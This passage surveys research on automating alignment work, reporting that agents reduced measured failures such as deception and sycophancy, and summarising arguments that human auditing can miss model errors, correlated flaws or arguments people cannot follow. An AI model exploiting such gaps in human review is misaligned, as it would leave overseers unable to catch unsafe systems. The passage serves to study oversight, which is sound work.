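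Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main human task in alignment research, because agents can already propose and run experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents trained models to reduce ten problems that people had already defined and could measure, such as deception and sycophancy. Guidance from experienced researchers didn't improve the results.

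Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan fails where people's judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes reviewers are most likely to miss. Models may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, or rely on arguments no person can follow.

Several individually sound results can also mislead if they all overlook the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more shared errors than human research, because the agents have the same parameters and training data. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but here they could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

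Auditing samples is reasonable when people can eventually check the work, for example by running a program or comparing a summary with its source. It can't settle questions that even careful experts tend to get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward, both of which they consider unsolved. One is to train models on easier tasks and predict how well the skill will carry over to harder ones. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

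The choice of auditors also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with less favourable attitudes to AI checked AI-generated labels more accurately because they let fewer errors through. Bonuses for good performance made no meaningful difference. Auditors also need to keep judging some cases before they see the model's output. Otherwise they may lose the skill they need to check it, as Bainbridge warned about factory operators.
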